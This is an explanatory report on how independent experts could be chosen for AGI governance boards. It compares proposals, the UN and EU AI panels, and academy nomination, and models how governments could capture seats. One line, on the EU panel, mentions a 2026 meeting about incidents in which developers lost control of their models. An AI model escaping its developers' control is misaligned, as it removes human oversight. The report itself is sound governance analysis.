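# How independent experts could be selected for AGI governance boards

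## What is an AGI governance board, and who would choose its experts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed that governments build it together or jointly supervise whoever does. An AGI governance board would direct or oversee a national or multinational AGI project, and might make decisions itself or only advise. No such board operates today. The closest equivalents are the expert panels on AI that the United Nations and the European Union appointed in 2026, but neither runs an AGI project.

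Most of the proposals describe some role for experts but contain much less about who would pick them. This is a serious gap, because whoever picks the experts can settle many of the board's conclusions before its first meeting.

### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI vary widely, and the one above falls somewhere in the middle. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis concede in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that the term has no agreed meaning. The research group Forethought uses a far more demanding definition than most in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where AGI must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise.

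Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, requires human-level performance across multiple cognitive domains and adds numerical thresholds, including a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or roughly 9 × 10²² calculations. That is less than a tenth of the 10²⁴ that Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, gives as the approximate size of ChatGPT. Christoph's figure may be a sensibly cautious trigger for monitoring, but it is much too low to mark AGI, since companies passed it years ago.

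If a board's powers begin or end when AGI arrives, the date may depend on which experts have seats. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions, the same model scored 62.7% through the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9% through an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. Given those two scores, competent people can disagree in good faith about what the model can do.

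### Experts and delegates

A state delegate represents a government and follows its instructions, while an independent expert serves in a personal capacity and takes no instructions from a government or a company. The distinction depends on the role and has little to do with nationality or training, so a professor at a state university can serve as an independent expert, and a first-rate computer scientist can serve as a delegate.

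This definition covers only what happens after the appointment. A government that knows candidates' views can choose someone who sincerely believes what it wants the board to conclude, and that person will meet the definition because they need no instructions. An expert who hopes for a second term, or whose laboratory depends on a ministry's grants, may also follow the government's wishes without being told to. It therefore makes sense to look for points of government control, meaning steps at which a government can choose, block, decline to renew or remove an expert.

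Governments have a respectable case for appointing delegates to the board, but it doesn't justify calling a seat independent and then filling it the same way. They would pay for the project, enforce its rules on their own territory and answer for the result, in democracies to voters. Miotti presents a multinational project as a way to bring advanced AI under democratic oversight, and Forethought defends giving the US a majority of the votes on grounds of political feasibility.

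### What the proposals say about expert seats

Hausenloy and colleagues propose MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else. They describe a treaty and a highly secure facility, but they name no board and therefore no expert seats. They list four considerations for choosing the researchers who would work there: expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, international representation. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an expert's judgement, or reasonably appear to. They do not specify who would apply these considerations. National authorities normally carry out security checks, so a government could keep a researcher out without sitting on a selection committee.

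In his later paper on the same consortium, Miotti proposes that development go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it is safe and beneficial. He does not explain there who would choose the experts, or what would happen if they and the leaders disagreed.

Forethought models its proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that states set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a representative on the board of governors, so all the governors would be state delegates. Votes would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other founding members together 15%, and all countries in good standing a further 10%. Investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no votes.

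The plan mentions experts only once: an "expert committee" decides whether a system qualifies as AGI when there is doubt. The draft treaty doesn't specify who appoints the committee, but its voting rules suggest that the United States could do so alone. Appointments are not on the list of major decisions that require a two-thirds majority, so they would need only a simple majority of votes, which the United States holds by itself.

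The draft treaty is interim, and its members must replace it with a definitive one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The committee's finding that AGI has arrived could therefore start the five-year period. A government content with 52% of the votes would have reason to prefer experts who are slow to reach that finding. Forethought labels the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

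Christoph's account for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes expert seats most fully. It proposes IAIGO, a treaty organisation under United Nations auspices with a General Assembly, an Executive Council, a Scientific Advisory Board and an Ethics and Equity Commission. Despite its name, the Scientific Advisory Board would approve or reject proposals for AGI research and could set the safety benchmarks that every project must meet before large-scale deployment.

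Its members would include researchers from the frontier labs OpenAI and DeepMind (companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) and from major universities, alongside independent experts from underrepresented regions. They would serve five-year terms, with at least two years between terms. Christoph proposes that the General Assembly elect the Executive Council "and other governance bodies", which presumably covers the scientists. The chapter on the organisation's structure doesn't specify who may nominate candidates or what would make them eligible.

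So the electorate chooses the experts, and governments hold most of its votes. Countries with advanced AI get 100 base votes each, a middle tier gets 50 and the rest get 25. Countries in the upper two tiers can get additional votes for technological contribution or population. Companies and civil society share 200 votes. Even if all 193 UN members joined and all were in the lowest tier, states would hold 4,825 votes, leaving companies and civil society with less than 4% of the total.

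Christoph limits any member or coalition to 40% of the voting power. A bloc at that limit would need only a little over a sixth of the remaining votes to elect a candidate by simple majority. If the election counted as a critical decision, which requires a two-thirds majority, the bloc could veto any candidate. Christoph also proposes staff rotation, strict conflict-of-interest policies and an independent watchdog committee to guard against regulatory capture, but the scenario he plans for is capture by technology companies, not governments.

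Another proposal, the open global investment model, does without a multinational board. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell their shares widely, including to foreign governments and private citizens abroad, while the host country (most likely the United States) would set the safety rules. Influence would come from shareholder votes and regulation. The core design reserves no seats for independent experts, although the host government could still insist on vetting technical staff.

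More recent calls for oversight have focused on powers. In October 2026 around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body that would set containment standards for AI with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). IPS Journal's opinion piece *Everyone involved, no one in charge* backs a plan by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for frontier AI. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits on 30 November on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Under the proposal, developers would show that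 their safeguards suffice before building anything more powerful.

All these plans need someone to judge whether a standard is good enough or a safeguard works. No one seems to have published a complete procedure yet for filling the expert seats on an AGI board, from the first list of candidates to the experts' last day in office.

### The steps of selection

Such a procedure would have seven steps, and a government can act at each.

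| Step | What happens | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the pool | Someone writes and publishes the criteria. Everyone who meets them belongs to the qualified pool and may become a member. | Press for criteria that its own people meet and others do not, such as a security clearance or experience in public office. |
| Nominating | Nominators, the people or bodies entitled to put names forward, propose candidates. | Nominate directly, or lean on nominators that depend on its money. |
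| Screening | Someone checks qualifications and conflicts of interest. | Withhold a clearance, or urge a strict reading of the rules for some candidates and a lenient one for others. |
| Shortlisting | Someone cuts the list down. A shortlist has more names than seats; a slate has exactly as many. | Put its own people on the committee that makes the cut, or ask the committee to drop a name. |
| Appointing | The appointing authority, the person or body whose decision makes a candidate a member, chooses from the shortlist or accepts or rejects the slate as a whole. | Take its favourites from a shortlist, or turn down slates until a more agreeable one arrives. |
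| Renewing | Someone decides whether a member may serve again. | Refuse a further term to a member whose votes it disliked. |
| Removing | Someone ends a member's term early. | Dismiss the member, or make the work impossible by cancelling a clearance, a salary or permission to travel. |

A board that screens experts for conflicts of interest can still admit someone who has one and require recusal, meaning the expert steps aside from a particular discussion or vote. It can also require a cooling-off period, which is a gap between working for an interested party and serving on the board, in either order. Under both rules, someone has to decide what counts as a conflict, and whoever decides may answer to a government.

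The steps also differ in how much attention they attract. Appointments make news, and a government that passes over a famous scientist faces questions. Eligibility criteria are set earlier, and few people notice them. A security clearance requirement can exclude the same scientist before anyone draws up a list of candidates, so nobody has to reject them.

Four methods promise to take some of these steps out of government hands:

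- Nomination by scientific academies, in which national or international academies of science put the names forward.
- An independent search committee, a small group outside government that looks for candidates, assesses them and hands over a shortlist or a slate.
- Peer election, in which the experts in the field vote for the members from among themselves.
- Random selection, in which a lottery draws the members from the qualified pool.

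Academies, search committees, elections and lotteries each replace only part of the appointment process. Academies can take over nominating candidates. A search committee takes over screening and shortlisting them, and usually does some of the nominating too. An election or a lottery can make the appointment itself, provided that no minister has to confirm the result. Under all four methods, somebody still has to define who qualifies, and the choice of method doesn't by itself determine who can end a member's service.

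### Sixty experts and nine seats

To compare the methods, suppose that 60 experts meet the published criteria for a board with nine seats. Twenty of them will vote however one government, or one bloc of allied governments, tells them to. The other 40 make up their own minds. These numbers are invented, and the 20 is not an estimate of how many real experts any government controls.

The bloc's 20 members are a third of the pool, so their proportional share of the nine-seat board is three seats. Four seats would let the bloc block any decision that requires two-thirds, and five would give it a majority. If the bloc could appoint whomever it liked, it would fill every seat with its own members.

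The bloc can also gain seats through weaker powers. Suppose it has no say over appointments but persuades the drafters to add a criterion that all 20 of its own candidates meet and half of the other 40 fail. The pool shrinks to 40, the bloc's candidates make up half of it, and their proportional share rises from three seats to four or five.

The length of a shortlist can also give the bloc a majority, even if nobody changes the criteria and the committee that draws up the list is scrupulously fair. Suppose the committee lists 18 candidates for nine seats, and six of them are the bloc's experts, matching their one-third share. If the bloc is the appointing authority and can choose freely from the list, it can seat all six and hold a two-thirds majority on the board. If the committee instead sent a slate of nine with three of the bloc's experts on it, the bloc could only accept or reject the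 slate.

In practice, nobody can identify the 20. Influence varies by degree and by issue, so an expert might follow a government's line on export controls but defy it on safety testing. Governments have good reason to hide any such arrangements, and some experts will not know how they would respond to pressure until they face it. A selection rule therefore cannot simply remove the 20 from the list, and nobody can check afterwards how many of them were chosen. But outsiders can read the rules and see who holds power at each of the seven steps.

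## How were the experts on the UN and EU AI panels chosen?

Both panels recruited through an open call, so experts could apply without a government's backing. The UN Secretary-General picked 40 people from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, approved them all in a single ballot. The European Commission picked 60 experts for the EU panel within national quotas, and no government voted on them. By contrast, governments directly nominate the advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

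All three bodies mainly advise. Governments would have far more at stake in a board that could halt an AGI project, so they would probably fight harder over who sits on it.

### Six months of drafts at the UN

UN member states agreed to create the scientific panel in September 2024 but left decisions about its membership for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. An early outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed independent experts, open nominations and a selection committee to oversee the process. It didn't specify who would sit on the committee.

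Within three weeks the two countries had dropped the committee. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by the civil-society digital governance project CADE, describes the proposal that replaced it on 19 March 2025. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to a separate committee. The experts would define the research areas, set up the working groups and oversee everything the panel published, while the advisers would contribute to work that the experts led. States would have elected two-thirds of the members, but those members would have had less power than the appointed experts.

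The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended giving the 40 advisory seats outright to member states, which would form a council alongside the expert committee. This arrangement would be honest because nobody would mistake a council member for an independent expert.

The next draft, of 15 May, brought back a committee and gave it more power. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people would appoint all 40 experts itself. Member states would nominate and elect ten of the committee's members through a new body called the Plenary on AI, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. If the committee decided by simple majority, the ten members elected by states could block any candidate by voting together, but would need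 at least one more vote to appoint anyone. The Plenary would also meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give the panel input.

On 4 June, less than three weeks after the May draft, the negotiators replaced the committee with the Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. He would launch an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people, one for each seat, for the Assembly to appoint as a slate. Governments lost their ten seats on the committee but gained a vote on the result, which the May draft had not given them.

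The basic procedure then stayed the same, but two clauses kept changing. One set out whose nominations the Secretary-General was to consider, and the other limited how many members could come from one country or institution. The June text, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, was followed by the United Nations' third and fourth revisions. The UN General Assembly adopted the final text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), on 26 August as resolution 79/325.

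| Version | Nominations that the Secretary-General must consider | Cap on members |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision | From member states and from others | None |
| Third revision | From member states and from others | Two per nationality |
| Fourth revision | None mentioned | Two per affiliation |
| Resolution 79/325 | From member states | Two per nationality and two per affiliation |

The resolution asks for "due consideration" of states' nominations, so the Secretary-General must consider governments' nominees but need not choose any of them. The final text mentions only nominations from states. The second and third revisions also included "other nominations", which could have come from an academy of sciences or a university.

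Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he says the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, while the countries of the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence. His account fits the clause's removal and later return, although he doesn't link it to particular drafts. It also suggests that governments don't always want control over experts. Some argued against it here, perhaps because their own researchers were likely to do well in an open competition anyway.

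The caps limit a single government's influence more than the nomination clause increases it. The fourth revision had no nationality cap, so one country could in theory have filled the whole panel with experts from at least 20 institutions, subject only to a looser requirement of geographical balance. With the cap restored, no country can have more than two of the 40 members.

### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

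The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, the position was unpaid, and each candidate had to submit a form and a CV of at most three pages. A government could back a candidate, but its nominee still had to submit both documents, because anyone who did not was ineligible.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the UN panel, or about 65 for each seat. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says three UN bodies carried out an "independent review": the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture.

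How independent that review was depends on whom it was meant to be independent of. No single government controls the ITU or UNESCO, but member states govern and fund both agencies. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies is part of the Secretary-General's staff. It helped screen the candidates and now coordinates the secretariat that supports those selected. Oweke writes that member states had been unwilling to give the office this coordinating role and wanted to draw on UN agencies more widely. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes a compromise in which the office coordinates and staff from the ITU and UNESCO take part. It adds that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings don't need UN approval.

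The FAQ also lists the selection criteria. Candidates needed outstanding expertise, and the panel as a whole had to balance disciplines, regions, genders and levels of economic development. There are no scores or weights, and no intermediate list. With 65 candidates for each seat, many sets of 40 could have met those criteria, so choosing among them required judgement. People outside the UN can check that the final list obeys the caps, but they cannot tell why one qualified computer scientist was chosen over another.

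That leaves much of the choice to the Secretary-General, who owes his job to governments. The General Assembly appoints him on the recommendation of the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a candidate. A Secretary-General who wants another term has reason to avoid offending any of the five. Guterres was in the last year of his second term when he presented the list, which probably made him freer than most. None of this is evidence that a government interfered, but the procedure relies on one official's willingness to resist pressure, and there would be little record of it if he gave in.

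### One vote on the whole list

IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reported that Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026. The Assembly considered them eight days later. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, which might otherwise have gone through without one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against (Paraguay and the United States), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states cast no recorded vote.

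Most of the American objections concerned the panel's existence. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. According to the news agency AP, she also criticised "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel.

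The complaint about transparency has some force, for the reasons above. The membership list offers less support for the worry about authoritarian influence. China has two members and Russia one, far too few to determine what a panel of 40 concludes. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado, also got seats, even though their government voted against the list that included them. This is the clearest sign in the process that an expert could join the panel without the support of their own government.

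Ukraine's representative supported the creation of the panel but expressed "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a senior position at a state-owned bank, as a possible conflict of interest. Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov without also voting against the other 39 experts, so it abstained. Mexico's representative, who praised the selection, regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on the list as a whole.

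Governments could not strike individual names from the slate, which protected every candidate on it. If they had been able to, Ukraine could have campaigned against Neznamov, but any other government could also have campaigned against a scientist whose findings it disliked. The resolution gives the Assembly no procedure for examining individual candidates and names nobody to judge the conflicts of interest they must disclose, so Ukraine's objection was recorded but nobody had to answer it.

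### How many members had a government behind them?

The UN hasn't published how many of the panel's members were nominated by states, which is a serious omission for a panel whose members are supposed to be independent of governments. Neznamov is the only state nominee who came up in the Assembly debate, so the number could be anywhere from one to 40. The UN could easily mark the state nominees on the list of members.

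Government positions are easier to count, at least roughly, because the United Nations' *Panel Members* carries a short biography of each expert. None of the 40 appears there as a minister or a ministry official. Five have a current role in a state agency, a state-backed institution or a government advisory body:

- Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.
- Yutaka Matsuo, a professor in Tokyo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.
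- Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, in which the Russian state has a majority stake, and chairs the country's national AI ethics commission.
- Leslie Teo is a senior director at AI Singapore, a national research programme.
- Jian Wang directs Zhejiang Lab, which the government of the Chinese province of Zhejiang helped to found.

That is one member in eight, but the figure depends on the definition used. The definition excludes professors at public universities, who would raise the figure a great deal, and members who only occasionally advise governments. The count may also miss people because the biographies are only two or three sentences long. Haitao Song's mentions "high-level policy-making" in China but no employer, while AP identifies him as the dean of an AI research institute in Shanghai. The five also differ a good deal. A professor who chairs a government committee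 can resign from it and keep his salary, whereas an employee of a state bank who resigned would lose his.

The nationality cap doesn't cover this kind of dependence, because it considers only members' nationalities. *Diversity of Thought and Experience* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) compares those nationalities with where the members work. Two members are US nationals, but nine are based in the United States. Eight come from African countries, but only three of them are based in Africa. Over half of the panel works in Europe or North America.

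Kherroubi Garcia regards this mainly as a matter of representation and argues that people who move abroad bring their experience with them. It also matters for government control. A researcher's visa, grants and access to computing power depend largely on the country where they work, and that country may be able to pressure a foreign national more easily than a citizen. A cap on government influence would therefore have to count the country of employment as well as nationality. The UN's affiliation limit helps, but it applies to each institution separately, so it doesn't limit how many members work in one country.

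Governments could also influence the panel through funding. The resolution provides no dedicated budget and encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel's first report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a private fund among its funders, but gives no amounts or conditions. They stress that this is not evidence that funders have captured the panel. They recommend pooling contributions, so that no government funds a particular piece of work, and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. Both measures would apply only after members are appointed, so a government could still try to influence their selection.

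### The EU panel: the Commission decides

The EU set up its panel to help enforce the AI Act, its main law on AI, and especially the rules for general-purpose models. The panel has more leverage than its UN counterpart because it can, by majority vote, send a formal alert about a model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, have the model evaluated and request measures. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

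The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the selection rules for the EU panel. The Commission publishes a call with criteria, assesses the applications and appoints the members. It must consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, on how many experts to appoint (at most 60), but the Board does not vote on who they are.

The European Commission invited applications on 16 June 2025 in *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and accepted them until 14 September. It announced the panel's 60 members more than eight months later, on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The UN had a list of names about three months after its call closed.

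National quotas apply to the 27 EU states and to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the single market. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one national on the panel, as long as a qualified person applies and the panel still covers the necessary fields. None may have more than three. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the 30 countries, so up to 12 can come from elsewhere.

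The European Commission's published list is within these limits. All 27 EU states have a member, as do Iceland and Norway, but Liechtenstein has none. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three. Eleven members are from elsewhere, including two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States and one from China.

A guaranteed seat may give a small country's government more influence over who is chosen than it seems to. If 200 qualified Germans apply for three places, the German government can't do much to steer the outcome. If only two qualified people apply from a country with one guaranteed place, its government could influence the choice considerably by encouraging a third person to apply or discouraging one of the two. The regulation also allows applicants to submit a statement from a national authority attesting to their expertise.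 Such a statement is weaker than a nomination, but it lets a government choose whom to support. However, few governments are likely to try to influence the selection, because only one seat in 60 is at stake.

The Commission has much more influence than any national government, and it keeps choosing people for roles after the members are appointed. The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair from among its members, but the Commission appoints them. For each task, the Commission may also appoint a rapporteur and two contributors, who do most of the work. It consults the chair first and can take security concerns into account. Members can work around the Commission's choices by preparing alerts on their own initiative.

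EU governments propose the members of the Commission, who may not take instructions from them afterwards. The Commission then chooses the experts, which puts them two steps away from national governments, further than in any other arrangement described here. This works because EU members already accept a supranational executive. A new multinational AGI project would start without one, and if its own management chose the experts, it would be appointing its own overseers. This is much less of a problem for the EU panel, because it advises the Commission on other organisations' models.

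### Who could act at each step

| Step | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the pool | The Assembly set the broad criteria, and the Secretary-General published the call. | The Commission set the criteria, after a committee of member states had approved the regulation. |
| Nominating | Individuals applied. States could nominate some of them. | Individuals applied. National authorities could vouch for some of them. |
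| Screening | Three UN bodies reviewed the applications. | The Commission assessed the applications. |
| Shortlisting | The Secretary-General drew up a slate of 40. | The Commission chose up to 60 and put the other qualified applicants on a reserve list. |
| Appointing | The Assembly voted on the whole slate. | The Commission appointed the members. |
| Renewing | The resolution sets three-year terms and is silent on second terms. | The Commission may renew the two-year terms, with no limit on how often. |
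| Removing | The resolution contains no procedure. | The Commission may dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, and replace them from the reserve list. |

National governments have the most formal power at the UN, where a majority of those voting could have rejected the slate. No single government could, as the American defeat showed. The Assembly can also revise the panel's terms, or decline to continue them, at a review planned for late 2027, more than a year before the first members' terms end. In the EU, the Commission has nearly all the formal power over individual appointments, leaving national governments with hardly any.

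The UN resolution has no procedure for replacing a panel member who leaves, so there could be pressure to strike a political deal over the seat. The EU has a reserve list of people who met the published criteria before anyone knew which seat would fall vacant. The Commission can choose anyone on the list, or open a new call for applications if necessary. Ranking the list and automatically appointing the next person would remove that discretion, but it might upset the balance of nationalities and disciplines.

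The limits of two seats in 40 and three in 60 both allow a country's nationals 5% of the seats. To control a majority on either panel, a bloc would need the nationals of at least 11 countries to take its side, even if each country had its full quota. This protection depends on the panel's size. On a nine-seat board, one seat is already 11%, and five countries with one seat each would have a majority. If every UN member belonged to the project, at least 184 of them would have no national on the board. Each appointment would then matter a great deal to many governments, and the selection would have to withstand pressure that is spread across more seats on a panel of 40 or 60.

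### Advisers whom governments name themselves

The International AI Safety Report surveys the science on the safety of advanced AI. The UK government commissioned it after hosting the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An advisory panel comments on the content.

The panel for the *International AI Safety Report* consists of representatives nominated by the 30 nations that the UK had invited to the summit, along with the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the UK government's membership notice of July 2025. Experts do not apply to join. Canada chose Mona Nemer, its government's Chief Science Advisor, and Brazil chose a university professor. The notice listed Australia's seat as "Awaiting nomination". A vacant seat stayed empty until the government concerned nominated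 someone, even if the country had many qualified experts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 29 countries and three international organisations as nominators. The list includes China but not the United States, so the country with the most frontier labs appears to have no nominee. When governments choose who fills a seat, they can also leave it vacant. The UN panel, by contrast, has two American members regardless of whether the US government approves.

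Governments have nearly complete control over who sits on the advisory panel but very little over what the report concludes. The nominees give technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorses any policy. This arrangement is sensible for a scientific survey because governments can read the text early and point out mistakes, while the chair can disregard a comment that serves only a national interest. It would fail on an AGI board that makes decisions, because the nominees themselves would vote.

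Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, whose members elected him in March 2026, and sits on the EU panel. He is the world's most cited computer scientist, and he was chosen through three very different procedures. The method of selection probably matters little for the few people at the top of the field. It matters more for the remaining seats, where hundreds of candidates may be about equally qualified and whoever chooses has more room to favour those with convenient views.

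A more recent proposal, *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), outlines a small independent body that would judge whether public answers about who controls frontier AI hold up. The term sheet assigns seats by profession rather than by country, with one member each from AI safety research, institutional investment, law or supervision, a sector that uses AI, and public health or another field with experience of accountability. Members would choose their own chair, serve fixed three-year terms, and be paid from a common pool. Only a majority of the other members could remove someone.

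Under the proposal, a member's independence depends on who can remove them and who pays them. The UN panel does fairly well on removal, since the resolution gives no one the power to dismiss an individual expert. Its members are unpaid, which avoids one kind of dependence but favours people whose employers can spare them. The Commission can dismiss members of the EU panel for breaking the rules, and it pays those it selects for a task.

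## Does nomination by scientific academies keep governments from choosing?

Nomination by an academy limits whom a government can appoint but usually leaves it some choice. The academy sends a list of names, normally to a president or minister, who can appoint only people on it. This keeps out unqualified loyalists. It does less to stop a government from choosing a qualified expert with convenient views, because a list of several good scientists may well include one.

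The final UN resolution gave academies no formal part in choosing the AI panel, so the evidence has to come from older bodies. Two of the most useful examples are an American board that reviews the handling of nuclear waste and Japan's national science council. Both countries' governments eventually refused or dismissed people whom scientists had nominated.

### Two names for every seat

In 1987 the US Congress created the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board to check the science behind the Department of Energy's plans for radioactive waste. The department had an interest in a favourable verdict, so Congress gave it no part in the appointments. Under the US Code's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* (2019), the President appoints the 11 members for four-year terms, but only from the National Academy of Sciences' nominees. Nominees must be eminent in a field of science or engineering, and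 the Academy must select them solely on their records of distinguished service. The Senate does not have to confirm the appointments.

The Academy is well placed to resist pressure over its list. It is a private organisation whose members elect new members, although Congress chartered it and federal agencies pay for many of its studies.

For the U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, the National Academy of Sciences may not nominate anyone who works for the Department of Energy, a national laboratory under contract to the department, or one of its nuclear waste contractors. Former employees are eligible. Peter Swift, who chairs the board, used to be a senior scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, which belongs to the department. A cooling-off period might have delayed his appointment, leaving the board without someone who knew the subject well.

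The President has a choice because the Academy must nominate more people than there are seats. It had to nominate at least 22 people for the first 11 seats, and it must nominate at least two for each later vacancy. It has no say in which of its nominees the President picks.

A president can also ignore the list. The law sets no separate deadline for filling later vacancies, and since 1995 members whose terms have expired have been able to stay until a successor takes office. *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board Waits on New Members* (Schneidmiller, 2019) reported that the White House already had a list of candidates in January 2019. A year later, *Nuclear Waste Tech Review Board Awaiting New Members* (Schneidmiller, 2020) reported no apparent movement on the vacant and expired seats. President Biden named six members in December 2022. When he announced another six in September 2024, the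 board still had four members appointed by Barack Obama, who had left office more than seven years earlier, according to *Biden appoints slate of new members to Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* (Exchange Monitor, 2024).

The delay may have had nothing to do with the names, since a small part-time board is easy to neglect. Doing nothing also has a drawback for a president, because his predecessors' appointees stay in place, but the Academy had no way to make him choose.

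The second Trump administration acted more directly. Camacho and Doyle (2025) report in *Trump dismantled the nuclear waste oversight panel. Now what?* that on 21 January 2025 the White House emailed every member except Swift, nine in all, telling them to resign within two days or lose their positions. One member told Nuclear Newswire, in *Independent nuclear waste board members asked to resign*, that they had chosen not to resign and had heard nothing since. In July the White House dismissed the remaining seven members apart from Swift, according to Camacho (2025) in *Trump axes nuclear waste oversight panel*. The board kept its staff and funding but now had one member.

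Swift attributes the January emails to a general effort to shrink government. The White House may not have been targeting particular opinions, since it kept him even though he was a Biden appointee like nearly all the others. He has not obviously deferred to the government since then. In July 2026 the board told the department that its new scheme for nuclear fuel sites would not remove the need for one or two deep underground repositories, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still needs ‘one to two’ repositories for spent nuclear fuel* (2026). The board also warned the department not to expect too much from recycling, because almost none of the existing spent fuel could plausibly be reused.

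Even so, the dismissals show that the Academy's role does little to protect members after appointment. The law details how members are appointed but contains nothing about how they can lose their seats. It also requires members from a broad range of disciplines, which one person cannot provide.

### What a second name is worth

The example of 60 experts, 20 of whom follow one bloc's instructions, shows how much choice a longer list gives a government. Suppose the academy draws names at random from the 60, and a government in the bloc picks one from the list it receives. If the academy sends only one name, the chance that it is one of the bloc's experts is 20 in 60, or 33%.

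If the academy sends two names, the government fails only when both come from the other 40 experts. The chance of this is 40/60 × 39/59, or about 44%, so the government succeeds 56% of the time. The same calculation works for longer lists.

| Names for each seat | Chance that the bloc can fill the first seat | Seats it can expect on a board of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 56% | 5.0 |
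| 3 | 71% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 88% | 7.9 |

The last column assumes that the academy draws a separate list for each of the nine seats and uses no name twice. With one name per seat, the bloc gets its proportional share of three seats on average. With two, it can expect five, which is a majority. The second name adds more to the bloc's expected seats than any later name does. Congress set the minimum at two names in the nuclear waste law.

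A government also has more choice when the academy submits one undivided list instead of tying each name to a seat. With an undivided shortlist of 18, like the search committee's, the bloc would get six seats on average instead of five. When names come in pairs, two of the bloc's experts sometimes compete for the same seat, and only one can be appointed. The first nuclear waste appointments used an undivided list, with at least 22 names for 11 seats. A president who controlled a third of the nominees could have expected to fill about seven seats with them.

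Sending a single name protects the board only if the government has to accept that nominee. A government that can refuse a nominee and ask for another is in effect choosing from a longer list. The right to refuse once raises its chance of filling the first seat with someone it prefers from 33% to 56%, and the right to refuse four times raises it to 88%.

Real academies choose names by judgement rather than at random, and that judgement can matter as much as the length of the list. If the academy recognises and excludes half of the bloc's 20 experts, the government's chance with two names falls from 56% to 36%, close to its chance with one name and no screening. If the academy instead overlooks half of the 40 independent-minded experts, perhaps because they are young or work outside universities, the chance rises to 76%.

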